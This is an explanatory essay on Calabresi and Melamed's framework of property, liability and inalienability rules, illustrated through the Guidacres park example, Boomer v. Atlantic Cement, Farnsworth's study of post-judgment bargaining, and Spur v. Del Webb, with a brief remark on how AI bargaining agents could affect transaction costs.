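# Property Rules and Liability Rules: When a Holding May Be Taken Only With Consent, and When Payment Is Enough

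## Three ways to protect an entitlement

Property rules and liability rules are two ways a legal system can protect what people hold. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the thing must get the holder's consent, and the holder can refuse any price. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy the thing without asking if they pay a price that a court or some other outsider sets. Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed introduced both terms in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), an article in the *Harvard Law Review*. They added a third way, the inalienability rule, under which the holder may not sell the thing.

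Calabresi was a Yale professor who had spent the 1960s applying economics to accident law. He began work on the article with Melamed, then a law student, while he was a visiting professor at Harvard in 1969–70. According to Kennedy and Fisher (2006), in *Introduction to Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed*, the review's editors nearly turned it down, and Calabresi had to explain to them in person what it was about. It became one of the most cited articles in American law. Krier and Schwab (1995), in *Property Rules and Liability Rules*, found 388 articles citing it in a database of law journals, which they considered an undercount.

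### Who holds it, and how firmly

Suppose Taney likes to make noise and Marshall, next door, likes silence. If the state stays out of it, the stronger neighbour wins, so any legal system has to decide whom to favour. Calabresi and Melamed call the favoured claim an entitlement, meaning a legally backed claim to have something, to use it or to be free from it. Even a state that seems to do nothing has usually made this choice. When the victim of a car accident gets no compensation, the state has in effect entitled the driver to be free of liability, and the police will stop the victim's friends from collecting the money by force.

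After the state decides who gets an entitlement, it must also decide how to protect it. Most of the article is about this second decision. The three kinds of protection differ in how much the state has to do.

- **Property rule.** The entitlement passes only in a voluntary sale, at a price the seller accepts. The state decides who starts with the entitlement and enforces that decision, but it never has to work out what the thing is worth.
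- **Liability rule.** Someone else may take or destroy the entitlement by paying what Calabresi and Melamed call an "objectively determined value". The holder's protest that they would have asked for more counts for nothing once an official has fixed the figure.
- **Inalienability rule.** The state forbids a sale between a willing buyer and a willing seller, in all circumstances or in some.

Each rule protects against particular events, so one object can fall under all three. A property rule protects Taney's house from Marshall, who can buy it only if Taney agrees. Only a liability rule protects it from the government, which can take the land for a road by eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use on payment of compensation. If Taney is drunk or mentally incompetent, he can't validly sell the house to anyone, so for the time being it is inalienable. Similarly, a society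 that bans the sale of kidneys will still make a careless driver pay for one he has destroyed.

Calabresi (2014) returned to the point forty years later in *A Broader View of the Cathedral* because readers kept missing that the framework applies to the situations in which entitlements shift, not to the things that shift. So it makes little sense to ask whether houses or books "are" property-rule goods. One has to specify who wants the thing and how they propose to get it.

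### Why consent can fail

Property rules are appealing because they leave deciding what an entitlement is worth to the people who know best, and nobody loses one against their will. The use of any other kind of rule therefore needs an explanation.

The 1972 article's answer starts from economic efficiency. An arrangement is efficient when no change would let the winners compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The economist Ronald Coase had argued in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960) that if bargaining cost nothing, people would reach an efficient result whoever held the entitlement at the start. Suppose clean air is worth $500 to Marshall, and the freedom to make smoke is worth $300 to Taney. If Marshall has the right to clean air, he keeps it. If Taney has the right to pollute, Marshall buys it from him for between $300 and $500. The air ends up clean in both cases. The starting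 point does affect who ends up richer, and since rich people will pay more for most things, it may slightly affect the amount of smoke too.

Economists call the obstacles to bargaining transaction costs. Calabresi and Melamed use the term very broadly, to include the trouble of finding people and drawing up contracts, ignorance of what others really want, and the expense of excluding those who refuse to pay their share. Their main example is a park.

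A tract called Guidacres consists of 1,000 parcels of land, each with a different owner who values it at $8,000. The neighbouring town has 100,000 citizens who would each pay $100 to have a park there. The land is therefore worth $8 million to its owners and $10 million to the citizens, and a sale at any total price between those figures would leave both groups better off.

The town may still not get its park, because each owner would like to be the last to sell. If the other 999 have sold at $8,000, the town has spent $7,992,000 and would still gain by paying the last owner anything up to $2,008,000. Each owner therefore has a reason to hide the true figure of $8,000 and ask for a share of the $2 million gain. The demands don't have to be extreme to stop the deal. If half the owners insist on $12,500 and the rest accept $8,000, the total price is $10,250,000 and the town won't buy. An owner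 who behaves like this is a holdout, a seller who refuses a price above their own true value in the hope of getting more.

The buyers have a similar problem. Suppose the owners have all agreed to sell for $8 million. The town now has to raise the money, and each citizen knows that the park will be open to everyone. So some citizens freeload by claiming that it is worth only $50 to them, or nothing, and counting on the others to pay. If more than 20,000 citizens say "nothing", the rest can't reach $8 million even if each of them gives the full $100.

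The trade fails because the only people who know the true values gain by concealing them, even though everyone is rational and no one is mistaken about the park.

Collective valuation gets round this by making their statements irrelevant. The town fixes a price of $8,000 a parcel and takes the land by eminent domain, so there is nothing for a holdout to hold out for. It then taxes each citizen for the benefit, and no one can freeload. A tax of $80 a head would cover the cost and leave every citizen $20 better off by their own reckoning. (The owners, it should be said, get none of the $2 million gain. A forced sale at exactly what the land is worth to them gives it all to the town.)

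A liability rule can be the better choice even where a voluntary deal is possible. Calabresi and Melamed suppose that the town could exclude freeloaders for $1 million and persuade the owners to be honest with $500,000 of advertising and cocktail parties. The market would then produce the park, because its total cost of $9.5 million would still be less than the $10 million it is worth. Whether a liability rule would have been cheaper depends on whether officials could have valued the land and the benefits for less than the $1.5 million spent on making the market work.

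Liability rules commonly apply to accidents. A driver can't negotiate in advance with everyone he might hit, because he doesn't know who they are. If the law required him to buy their consent first, he could not drive. Instead, if he negligently injures someone, he pays damages set by a court. A thief, by contrast, knows whose goods he is taking and could have offered to buy them, which is part of the reason criminal law imposes a penalty greater than the price of the goods.

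### Four rules for a smoking factory

The two decisions, who holds the entitlement and how the law protects it, fit together most neatly in pollution cases. Suppose Taney now owns a factory whose smoke drifts over Marshall's land. Marshall asks a court for an injunction, an order to stop. The court has four possible answers.

| | Consent needed (property rule) | Payment enough (liability rule) |
|---|---|---|
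| **Neighbour is entitled to clean air** | Rule One: the factory must stop unless the neighbour agrees to let it continue. | Rule Two: the factory may continue if it pays the neighbour damages set by the court. |
| **Factory is entitled to pollute** | Rule Three: the factory may continue unless it agrees to stop, at a price it accepts. | Rule Four: the neighbour may stop the factory by paying it compensation set by an official body. |

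Lawyers already knew Rules One to Three. Calabresi and Melamed noticed Rule Four because their scheme had an empty box for it. An Arizona court independently arrived at much the same remedy in a dispute between a cattle feedlot and a property developer.

To choose among the rules on efficiency grounds, Calabresi and Melamed would have a judge first ask who can avoid the harm most cheaply. If a filter on Taney's chimney would cost less than any step Marshall could take, and less than the harm itself, Taney is the cheapest avoider. The judge should then apply Rule One and expect him to fit the filter. If it is clearly cheaper for Marshall to put up with the smoke or move away from it, the judge should apply Rule Three. Nobody needs to bargain in either case, so it doesn't matter how hard bargaining would be.

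Often the judge does not know who values the entitlement more. A property rule may still work if bargaining is easy, because the parties can correct the judge's mistake themselves. Suppose the judge wrongly gives Marshall the right to stop Taney's factory from emitting smoke, when emitting it is worth more to Taney than clean air is to Marshall. Taney can pay Marshall to put up with the smoke, or buy Marshall's land. The mistake costs Taney money, but the factory stays open, as it should.

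With 10,000 Marshalls that repair is no longer available. Under Rule One Taney must buy out all of them, and any one can be a holdout. Under Rule Three they must collect money to buy out Taney, and many will freeload. Whatever the judge decides at the start will probably stand, right or wrong. (The obstacles may be lopsided. If Taney could for some reason buy the neighbours out easily while they could never organise to buy him out, the judge should normally start with the neighbours as holders, because a mistake in that direction can still be undone.)

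Calabresi and Melamed recommend liability rules when the judge can't tell who the cheapest avoider is and the parties can't bargain to correct a wrong guess. Rule Two then works as a kind of experiment, in which the court charges the factory for the harm and sees how it responds. If the factory pays and carries on, the smoke was evidently worth more than the damage, and if it closes or cleans up, the smoke wasn't. Where the cheapest avoider is known or bargaining is cheap, they see no efficiency reason to run the experiment, which costs money and forces a price on people who never agreed to it.

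Calabresi and Melamed thought that efficiency was only one reason to choose a rule. A society may also choose one because it wants one group to be richer or because someone was there first. Reasons for making an entitlement inalienable include preventing harm to outsiders and protecting sellers from their own bad bargains. The article's examples include a man who sells a kidney and a man who sells himself into slavery.

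### When the official price is wrong

The experiment depends on an accurate price. In the Guidacres example, Taney might say that his parcel is worth $12,000 to him, although several neighbours have sold identical parcels for $10,000. He may be holding out for more money, or he may be attached to the place. No official can reliably tell which, so, as Calabresi and Melamed concede, under eminent domain the government pays what the land is worth "objectively", knowing that this may be wrong.

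They allow for errors in both directions, but Krier and Schwab point out that overpayment is unlikely in practice. People who value their land at less than the market price have mostly sold it already. Those who remain tend to value it at the market price or above, so a court that awards market price will tend to underpay them. In Guidacres, that could reverse the result. If the owners' true values averaged $12,000 and the town paid $8,000, the town would record a profit even though it had destroyed $12 million of value to create a park worth $10 million.

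The same thing can happen with smoke. Krier and Schwab give an example based on the work of the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky. A factory's smoke does $120,000 of harm, and it would cost the factory $100,000 to stop polluting, so it ought to stop. But the court estimates the harm at $90,000. The factory pays that amount and goes on polluting, which saves it $10,000 and leaves society $20,000 worse off than if it had stopped.

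Krier and Schwab trace how many later writers reduced the 1972 test to a slogan that favours property rules when transaction costs are low and liability rules when they are high. But whatever makes bargaining difficult often makes valuation difficult too. If smoke affects ten thousand neighbours, it is hard to negotiate with them all and hard to find out how much it harms each one. When bargaining and valuation both work badly, Krier and Schwab see no general reason to prefer liability rules.

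According to Kennedy and Fisher, Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued that a court dealing with pollution or accidents need not get each victim's loss right. It can charge the average harm for cases of that type, because the polluter then has to weigh its gain against that charge. Krier and Schwab asked how the court was supposed to learn the average. Kaplow and Shavell's argument looks strongest for harms that recur in large numbers, such as ordinary car accidents, and rather weak for a family's only house. They mostly favoured property rules where the taker wants possession of the thing itself.

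Critics have also challenged the other half of the slogan, that property rules are better when transaction costs are low. In 2005, Hylton reported in *Property Rules and Liability Rules, Once Again* that newer studies of bargaining had overturned or badly weakened this claim.

Most of these writers assume that the official price should imitate the price the parties would have agreed on. Calabresi came to think this view too narrow, and also a poor description of what courts do, since juries sometimes award far more than would make the victim whole. In his later view, a community sometimes sets the price to imitate a market, sometimes to achieve what a regulation would, and sometimes to make a certain kind of taking as frequent or as rare as it wants. A price can therefore misstate the owner's loss and still serve the community's purpose.

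All of this assumes that bargaining with many people is expensive. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents, which search, negotiate and buy on a person's behalf, could sharply reduce the costs of finding partners and making contracts. They also expect new frictions, such as congestion and deliberately obscure prices, and they leave the net effect open. If they are right about the savings, more disputes would pass the 1972 test for a property rule, and it would be harder to justify taking something without consent because there were too many people to ask.

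Bargaining by AI agents would not eliminate transaction costs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a paper on firms that automate their workforces, considers whether such bargaining could cure the harm that these firms do to one another. It concludes that it could not, because each firm would still do best for itself by automating even if negotiation were free. Guidacres has a similar problem. A thousand software agents could exchange offers in seconds, but each would still have a reason to conceal that its owner would accept $8,000. Calabresi and Melamed counted that concealment as a transaction cost.

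Under the 1972 test, a taker who wants to skip the owner's consent must show that asking first was not practicable and that someone can put a tolerable price on what the owner loses. Courts have treated actual takers differently, among them a cement company, a ship's captain in a storm, a city government and an AI developer in need of books. When may someone, including an AI system, take first and pay afterwards?

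## Boomer v. Atlantic Cement: a polluter pays and stays open

Two years before Calabresi and Melamed published their article, New York's highest court applied the remedy they would call Rule Two to a cement company. Atlantic Cement had opened a large plant at Ravena, about 11 miles below Albany, in September 1962. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co*, the trial judge, Herzberg (1967), put the cost of building it at more than $40 million. Neighbouring landowners sued in 1964 over the dust, smoke and vibration. They included Oscar Boomer, who sold used car parts and gave the case its name, and the Kinleys, who owned a dairy farm and stayed in the case longest.

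Herzberg agreed that the plant was a nuisance, meaning an activity that unreasonably interferes with other people's use of their land, but he refused to order it to stop. He awarded damages only for the harm up to the trial, so the neighbours would have to sue again for any later harm. He also calculated a single final payment, totalling $185,000 for all seven plaintiffs, in case both sides preferred to settle the matter for good, but they did not take up the suggestion.

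New York precedent favoured the neighbours. In *Whalen v. Union Bag & Paper Co.*, a pulp mill that had cost more than a million dollars had polluted a stream and damaged a farm below it. The farmer's loss was small, perhaps $100 a year, but the court still ordered the mill to stop. From then on, a neighbour who proved substantial damage from a nuisance got an injunction, even if it cost the polluter far more than it saved the neighbour. The court had refused an injunction to the owners of a rocky riverbank after a power company raised the water, but those owners had lost nothing.

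By the time the Ravena case reached the Court of Appeals, Atlantic had invested more than $45 million in the plant and employed over 300 people there. In *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co* (1970), the court voted four to one to set the *Whalen* rule aside. Judge Bergan told the trial court to grant an injunction and to lift it once Atlantic had paid each owner permanent damages, a single sum for all past and future loss to the property. Payment would also place a servitude on the land, a lasting burden that would bar the owners and any later buyers from further suits over the nuisance.

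Bergan's order created a liability rule, even though it used an injunction, which is how courts normally enforce property rules. Atlantic could end the injunction on its own by paying sums that a court had fixed, and an owner who wanted clean air more than any sum of money could not keep the injunction in force. Under *Whalen*, Atlantic would have needed each owner's agreement to go on making cement.

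### What an injunction would have been worth

Suppose the court had followed *Whalen*. If $185,000 was an accurate measure of the harm, the neighbours would have gained from selling their injunction for anything above that. Atlantic would have gained from buying it for anything less than the cost of closing. The $45 million investment is a rough stand-in for that cost. (The real figure might be lower, since a closed plant has some scrap and resale value, or higher if the business was very profitable. If Atlantic could have ended the nuisance for $5 million, it would never have paid the neighbours more than that.)

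On these numbers, the two sides had about $44.8 million to divide. An even split would have given the neighbours about $22.6 million, roughly 122 times their loss. Like the last landowner at Guidacres, the last neighbour to sign could have tried to claim most of what was left, since any one of the seven could have kept the plant shut.

Any price in that range keeps the plant open, so how much the neighbours get is a question of fairness rather than efficiency. The efficiency case against the injunction therefore rests on the risk that the parties would fail to agree and on the cost of bargaining.

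Bergan, writing for the majority, didn't distinguish between these. He wrote that following the old rule literally would close the plant at once, which assumes that nobody would strike a deal. But when he considered an injunction that would take effect later, he wrote that the parties could settle at any time "if defendant paid enough money", and that the threat of closure would increase the pressure on Atlantic. Here he expected a deal and seems to have disliked its likely terms.

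### Judge Jasen's dissent

Judge Jasen agreed that the lower courts had chosen the wrong remedy, but he would have kept the old rule. He accused the majority of "licensing a continuing wrong", since the company could go on harming its neighbours as long as it paid a fee. The majority answered that the payment would cover all of the neighbours' economic loss, but this did not address the moral part of his complaint.

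His point about incentives is harder to dismiss. Once Atlantic had paid, he argued, it would have no reason to reduce the dust. If someone invented a $100,000 filter five years later that would end the nuisance, a company that still owed damages every year might well buy it to avoid further payments. But Atlantic would already have paid $185,000 for the right to pollute indefinitely and would save nothing by buying the filter, so the neighbours would have to buy it for the company themselves.

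Bergan replied that the risk of paying permanent damages would encourage cement makers to look for cleaner methods. This is plausible for a company that is still choosing a site or has not yet been sued, but the Ravena plant would no longer have that incentive once the damages were paid. Herzberg's original remedy would have preserved the incentive but required a new lawsuit every few years. Jasen's argument is therefore stronger against permanent damages than against liability rules in general.

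Jasen also pointed out that the dust endangered many people besides the plaintiffs. He cited research that classed fine airborne particles as the kind of air pollution most hazardous to health. The majority said that only these plaintiffs had asked for a remedy, and that health authorities remained free to act. Bergan thought that controlling air pollution would take research, public money and regional regulation, which a court could not supply while settling a private dispute.

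That is a fair description of what courts can do, but it undercuts the use of Rule Two as an experiment. Atlantic's willingness to pay could show that the cement was worth more than the harm only if the damages covered all the harm, and they covered just seven properties.

The dissent then turned to New York's constitution, which allowed the taking of private property for public use, with just compensation, but did not mention taking it for private use. Jasen concluded that a court could not impose a servitude on someone's land for the benefit of a cement company. The majority had relied on older cases in which courts let elevated railways and a gas plant keep operating after paying permanent damages. Jasen replied that those businesses served the public. He saw no public benefit in Atlantic's plant, although a defender of the ruling could have pointed to the 300 jobs there. The majority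 did not answer the objection directly. *Judicially Licensed Pollution*, a law-review note on the case, adopted Jasen's description in its subtitle, which called the ruling a condemnation of private property for private use.

Jasen proposed an injunction that would take effect in 18 months unless Atlantic ended the nuisance first. He did not want to drive the plant out of the Albany area. He accepted the trial court's finding that the plant already had the most modern dust controls available, but thought better ones could be developed in that time. He also thought Atlantic should have to develop them, because it had built the plant knowing that the neighbours were there.

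The majority doubted that any single company could produce a breakthrough on a timetable, since progress depended on the cement industry worldwide. It expected Atlantic to ask for more time. If the industry still had no solution after 18 months, Bergan wrote, a court "would be hard put to close down this one cement plant". This probably defeats Jasen's proposal, because a deadline that Atlantic knew the court did not expect to enforce would have put little pressure on the company.

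Later evidence about the technology partly supports each side. By the spring of 1971 Atlantic had spent $1.6 million switching its main fuel from coal to oil, adding a spray system to the conveyors from the quarry, and replacing one set of dust collectors with fibreglass bags. The plant had supposedly already installed everything available, but evidently it could do more. The neighbours, however, testified that conditions were the same as before. Atlantic also spent the money while the amount of its damages was still undecided, so we can't infer from the spending what it would do once it had paid.

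### What the neighbours received

The case went back to the trial court. Four of the seven plaintiffs settled in September 1970, and the other three, Boomer, the Meilaks and the Kinleys, went to a second trial in April and May 1971 (Dunne, 1972, *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co*).

The plaintiffs' lawyers used Jasen's constitutional point to argue that, since a private company was taking the land for its own use, it should pay what a private company would have to pay an unwilling seller. They called this the "contract price". In effect, they were asking for as much in damages as their clients could have demanded with an unconditional injunction. The Kinleys wanted $970,000, Boomer $350,000 and the Meilaks $150,000.

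Cross-examination showed that there was little to base such a price on. Boomer said his figure reflected the years until the younger of his two sons, who was 11, retired at 65, because the boys might like to go into the salvage business. One of his expert witnesses had multiplied the market value by two or three. The witness agreed that he could have used four or five, but didn't think he could have used six or seven. Dunne found the theory highly speculative. He also refused to punish Atlantic, because he did not regard its conduct as morally culpable.

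Market value was only slightly more certain. For each property, the figures below compare the drop in value that one expert for the owners and one for the company attributed to the nuisance.

| Property | Owners' expert | Company's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Boomer | $97,700 to $5,000: a loss of $92,700 | $36,000 to $27,000: a loss of $9,000 |
| Meilak | $90,000 to $4,000: a loss of $86,000 | $34,800 to $26,100: a loss of $8,700 |
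| Kinley | $420,500 to $25,000: a loss of $395,500 | $140,000 to $105,000: a loss of $35,000 |

The owners' estimate was roughly ten times the company's in each case. The company's expert had taken exactly a quarter off the value of every property, whether it was a dairy farm or a used-parts yard, which suggests a rule of thumb more than a measurement.

Boomer and the Meilaks settled after the trial, in talks that included the judge. The court valued the Kinleys' farm at $265,000 without the nuisance and $125,000 with it, so it awarded them $140,000 in permanent damages. It added $35,000 for the harm between October 1962 and June 1967. Kane (1973), in *Kinley v. Atlantic Cement Co*, upheld the total of $175,000 on appeal.

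One farm therefore received almost as much as the first trial judge had suggested for all seven properties. The comparison is a little unfair, because land prices had risen and only $140,000 of the award was for permanent loss. Still, a company deciding whether to pay and keep operating needs to know the price, which in this case depended a good deal on which judge heard the evidence and when.

The retrial is also slight evidence of what would have happened under the old rule. The three remaining owners together asked for $1.47 million, about 3 per cent of what Atlantic had invested. A demand made in court is not a final offer, and owners who could shut the plant might have asked for far more. But they were willing to name a figure, so permanent closure seems unlikely, at least if they would have stayed willing once they had an injunction.

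### Twenty cases in which nobody bargained

Following Coase, economists had long assumed that people in this position would bargain if it was easy to do so, an assumption usually called the Coase theorem. In *Do Parties to Nuisance Cases Bargain After Judgment?*, first published in 1999, the law professor Ward Farnsworth investigated what had happened in real disputes.

He looked for cases in which bargaining should have been easy. He used the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis to pick twenty nuisance cases with few parties and a single issue, in which the court had given one side an outright entitlement, such as an injunction, instead of damages. All had gone to appeal. He then asked the lawyers on both sides whether their clients had bargained after the judgment, and whether they would have if the other side had won.

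The parties did not bargain after judgment in any of the twenty cases, and in most of them nobody had tried. None of the lawyers thought the opposite result would have led to a bargain, as Farnsworth recalled in a later survey of the evidence, *The Empirical Accuracy and Judicial Use of the Coase Theorem (Vel Non)*.

The lawyers mostly gave two reasons. Their clients had come to hate each other, and many of them did not think of the right at stake as having a cash value. Shmueli, in *Post-Judgment Bargaining with a Conversation with the Honorable Professor Guido Calabresi*, reports that some clients in the same study regarded an offer of money as a bribe. Farnsworth compared this with paying noisy people in a cinema to be quiet, which few of us would do because it would concede that they had a right to make noise.

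Even limited hatred can stop a deal. Suppose an injunction is worth $10,000 to the winner and costs the loser $20,000, so a sale would produce a joint gain of $10,000. The winner dislikes the loser enough to want an extra $6,000 before dealing with him, and the loser would give up $5,000 to deny the winner the satisfaction. The lowest price the winner will take is now $16,000 and the most the loser will offer is $15,000, so the injunction stays in place.

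By the same arithmetic, grudges would have had to outweigh tens of millions of dollars to block a sale in Ravena, so the study may not apply there. Farnsworth himself thought bargaining might be more common between companies with a lot at stake, as in patent disputes.

The study has other limits, most of which he admitted. Twenty cases is a small sample, and the lawyers could only guess what would have happened under the opposite judgment. More seriously, people who fight a neighbour all the way through an appeal are probably the angriest or the least inclined to bargain, because more reasonable people will have settled long before. Eric Posner, another law professor, pointed out that most lawsuits settle, and thought it would be surprising if the obstacles to a deal rose sharply as soon as the court gave judgment.

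A defender of the Coase theorem could also say that the courts had given each right to the party who valued it more, leaving nothing to bargain over, though it would be remarkable if judges had done so in all twenty cases. Or the defender could count hatred as a transaction cost, in which case bargaining was never easy and the cases do not contradict the theorem. Farnsworth accepted that the term can be defined this way, but thought that the definition gave little help to a judge who wants to know whether the parties will bargain.

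### Experiments and other disputes

In some laboratory experiments, people are willing to negotiate to reach the outcome that is best for them jointly. Farnsworth's survey cites tests published by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer in 1982 as an example. He adds that the results depend on how the experimenter sets up the choice, and that in other experiments people ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

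Laboratory volunteers don't usually have a history of suing each other, so *Emotional bargaining after litigation* (2024), an experiment in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, tried to create animosity between people before they negotiated. The deal rate fell under one of the treatment conditions, by three percentage points before any statistical adjustment. The paper offers two explanations for so small an effect. People may have bargained rationally despite their anger, or the experimenters may have been unable to make them angry enough. The second seems quite likely, since it is hard to see how a laboratory session could reproduce what someone feels after several years of a neighbour's dust. The result is therefore better evidence of how irritation affects bargaining than of how a long feud does.

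Shmueli found a setting in which people who hate each other often bargain. Under Jewish law a marriage ends only when the husband willingly gives his wife a *get*, a bill of divorce. Some husbands refuse, or demand money for it. In several countries wives have sued these husbands for damages in the civil courts, often hoping to give up the award in exchange for the divorce. Shmueli reports a study by Amihai Radzyner of eleven such claims in Israel. In all eleven the rabbinical court had threatened not to arrange a divorce while the claim stood, because a husband under financial pressure may not be acting willingly. The wife obtained her divorce in ten cases, but in some of those the husband also paid the damages, so fewer than ten wives gave up the award in exchange for the divorce.

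The difference from Farnsworth's cases may be what the winner still wants. A neighbour with an injunction already has peace and quiet, and need never speak to the loser again. A wife awarded damages has money, but her husband still has what she sued for, and he would like to escape the bill. Enemies apparently will deal if each badly needs something from the other. Under an injunction, Atlantic would have badly needed the consent of neighbours who, with the plant silent, needed nothing from it. The prices they named do suggest that several would have liked its money.

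Parties who start bargaining may still fail to reach a deal. Shmueli mentions Leslie Rosenthal's research on an 1858 case about sewage from Birmingham in the River Tame, in which the parties bargained after the litigation but the talks eventually broke down.

Farnsworth's survey describes two studies from outside the courtroom with results similar to his own. John Donohue examined an Illinois programme that randomly assigned unemployed workers to two groups. In one, a worker who found a job and kept it for four months could claim $500. In the other, the employer could claim the $500. If people bargained freely, it would not matter who was due the money, since a worker could offer it to an employer in return for a job, and an employer could offer it as a signing bonus. In practice, people were far more likely to claim the money when it belonged to the worker. The workers and employers were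 strangers with no quarrel, so hatred can't explain the difference, but awkwardness or not knowing about the scheme might.

Robert Ellickson studied ranchers and farmers in Shasta County, California, where cattle strayed onto other people's land. The law made the cattle owner pay for the damage in some areas but not in others. Coase had used this situation as an example, and would have expected the neighbours to bargain from whatever the law said. Ellickson's interviews showed that they settled their disputes by local ideas of neighbourly behaviour instead.

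Field evidence fairly consistently suggests that ordinary people in a dispute with someone they know rarely sell their legal rights, though lawyers can all name cases in which people did. A court therefore takes a real risk when it grants an injunction expecting the parties to trade it to whoever values it most.

Few judges seem to reason this way. Farnsworth asked 70 state and federal judges about the Coase theorem. Three could state it accurately, and none believed it had ever influenced a decision.

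### When the first decision sticks

Calabresi and Melamed expected a mistaken injunction to last in a dispute with thousands of neighbours. If even two neighbours seldom bargain after judgment, it can last just as long in a small dispute. Eric Posner therefore recommended damages for nuisances that cause anger and hard feelings.

But a mistaken price lasts too. If a court had accepted the company's figure of $9,000 for Boomer's loss when the loss was actually closer to $90,000, nothing that happened later would have corrected the error. Boomer could have gotten clean air only by paying Atlantic to stop.

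The lack of bargaining also weakens one of the main complaints about injunctions, that they let a few neighbours extort money from a business. Farnsworth's winning plaintiffs did not use their injunctions to extract any payment. Ian Ayres and Kristin Madison doubted that his finding was general, but conceded that if it were, there would be little reason to think that plaintiffs seek injunctions for that purpose. The *Boomer* majority's two worries, that the plant would close and that the neighbours would extort money, are therefore in tension. If the neighbours were willing to sell, the plant would have stayed open at a high price, and if they would never have sold, there would have been no extortion. Both could happen only if a holdout asked for too much and the deal failed, which is possible with seven owners but is not what the lawyers in Farnsworth's study described.

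In *The Economics of Enmity* (2002), Farnsworth rejected Posner's advice and argued that courts should normally grant the injunction and ignore the bad feeling, even when it will prevent a sale. Anger can be a justified response to bad treatment, and judges are poorly placed to tell justified anger from spite. The prospect of facing an angry neighbour with an injunction also gives a company a reason to behave well. Posner's approach would tend to spare a defendant the injunction because he had made his neighbours furious.

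Farnsworth allowed an exception where the parties' enmity would impose significant costs on innocent third parties. If the owners at Ravena had been too angry to sell at any price Atlantic could pay, there would have been a strong case for applying the exception, because 300 people worked at the plant.

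## Spur v. Del Webb: the complaining party pays

Two years after *Boomer*, the Supreme Court of Arizona ordered a polluter to leave and the developer who had complained to pay for the move.

The polluter was a cattle feedlot in farming country 14 or 15 miles west of Phoenix. Its first owners set up their pens in 1956, and by 1959 there were 25 feedlots and dairies within seven miles. That May the Del E. Webb Development Company bought 20,000 acres nearby to build Sun City, a retirement town. It paid $15 million, or $750 an acre, when land on the edge of Phoenix cost about $2,000 an acre. Spur Industries took over the feedlot in 1960 and enlarged it from 35 acres to 114. Webb built south towards the cattle until its housing lots became almost impossible to sell.

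The reason is fairly clear from the court's account of the facts, which *spur v delwebb brief* reproduces at length. By December 1967 Webb's land came within 500 feet of Spur's, and Spur was feeding 20,000 to 30,000 cattle. Thirty thousand cattle produce over a million pounds of wet manure a day. Spur managed the lot well, but the flies and the smell still spoiled the outdoor life Webb had advertised, and Webb said more than 1,300 lots were unfit to sell for housing.

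The parties tried to bargain before going to court. According to local press coverage from 1967 through the News-Sun's *Court picks defendants* (1973), Webb looked into buying Spur's land, but the talks failed. The homeowners' association suggested that Spur move the pens to Tolleson, where it already had some. Spur refused because the people of Tolleson would object to the smell too. Webb then sued for an injunction, and 29 property owners sued for damages.

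In September 1970 Judge Kenneth Chatwin ordered Spur to close the feedlot in three stages, starting with the pens nearest Sun City. A few weeks later Spur said it had solved the problem with a perforated pipe that released a neutralising vapour, smelling faintly of wintergreen, whenever the wind blew towards the town. The system had cost about $4,000 to install and would cost $12,000 a year to run. Spur's own officers were the ones vouching for it, but if it worked, it was easily the cheapest cure anyone had proposed.

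### Why the developer had to pay

On appeal, a unanimous court held that a developer could get an injunction against a lawful business that had become a nuisance only because of the developer's houses, but that the developer had to compensate the business. Cameron (1972) wrote for the court that these were the only two questions it needed to answer.

If only Webb had suffered, the court would have denied it relief because it had "come to the nuisance", meaning that it chose to settle beside an activity that was already there. Most American courts treat arriving second as one factor among several. Collins explains in *Indemnification Of A Nuisance Defendant* (1973) that an absolute defence would let the first person to open a piggery in an empty district decide for ever what everyone could do with the surrounding land. The residents of Sun City had also come to the nuisance, but the court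 did not hold this against them. It regarded them as the public, and an Arizona statute declared fly-breeding places in populous areas a danger to public health.

So the feedlot had to move or close for the residents' sake. But Spur had done nothing wrong, since nobody choosing a site for cattle in 1956 could have known that a city would appear next to it. Webb could see the cattle when it bought the land, and it had profited from rural prices. The court therefore ordered Webb to pay "a reasonable amount of the cost of moving or shutting down". It limited this remedy to developers who foreseeably bring a population into a farming or industrial area and so make an injunction necessary.

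The argument from foresight is weaker for the larger feedlot than for the original one, because Webb began selling homes in 1960 and Spur kept expanding until 1962. Collins mentions this in a footnote but thinks Webb was still the immediate cause of the trouble because it brought people in. That may be right about blame, but a business that expects its neighbours to buy it out at full cost has little incentive to stop building when they arrive.

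The court also left unclear how much Webb had to pay. It referred in one paragraph to a reasonable amount of the cost, and in the next to the damages that Spur had sustained as a reasonable and direct result of the injunction. Collins shows that the amount may depend on the legal theory behind the award. If Webb had to pay because it had been unjustly enriched, its payment might be limited to its own gain. If it had to pay because Spur had carried out Webb's duty, it would owe Spur's entire loss.

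Spur also tried to make Webb share the cost of the residents' ongoing suits for damages, but the trial court dismissed the claim. In 1973 Cameron considered whether the first ruling had already settled the matter, and the court voted four to one to let Spur bring Webb into the suits. The News-Sun complained that about 145 residents had lost the right to choose whom they sued.

### Did Webb have a choice?

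Lawyers usually give *Spur* as the example of Rule Four. On this reading, Spur was entitled to run its feedlot, but Webb could take that entitlement by paying a price set by a court.

Krier and Schwab accept the label but question it in a footnote. Rule Four implies that Webb could decide whether stopping the smell was worth the money, but the court ordered Spur to move and Webb to pay. Calabresi and Melamed define a liability rule as one that lets someone destroy an entitlement "if he is willing to pay" for it. Webb had sought an injunction hoping to pay nothing, and nobody asked whether it was willing to pay for one.

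The timing strengthens the doubt. The News-Sun reported that the feedlot moved in 1971, before the Supreme Court decided that Webb owed anything. If so, Webb could not have changed its mind after seeing the price. Atlantic Cement, by contrast, could have closed its plant if the damages had exceeded the plant's value.

The distinction matters because much of the later theory of liability rules is about who gets to choose. A court that orders both the move and the payment has to decide that the houses are worth more than the cattle. Under a true Rule Four, the court would estimate only what the move would cost Spur, and Webb would then decide whether to pay that amount.

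### Calls and puts

In economists' terms, Rules Two and Four each create a call option, which is the right to force a purchase at a fixed price. Someone who has a call on a house at $200,000 can make the owner sell for that amount, and will do so if the house is worth more than that to them. Rule Two gives the polluter a call on the neighbours' clean air, and Rule Four gives the neighbours a call on the polluter's right to pollute.

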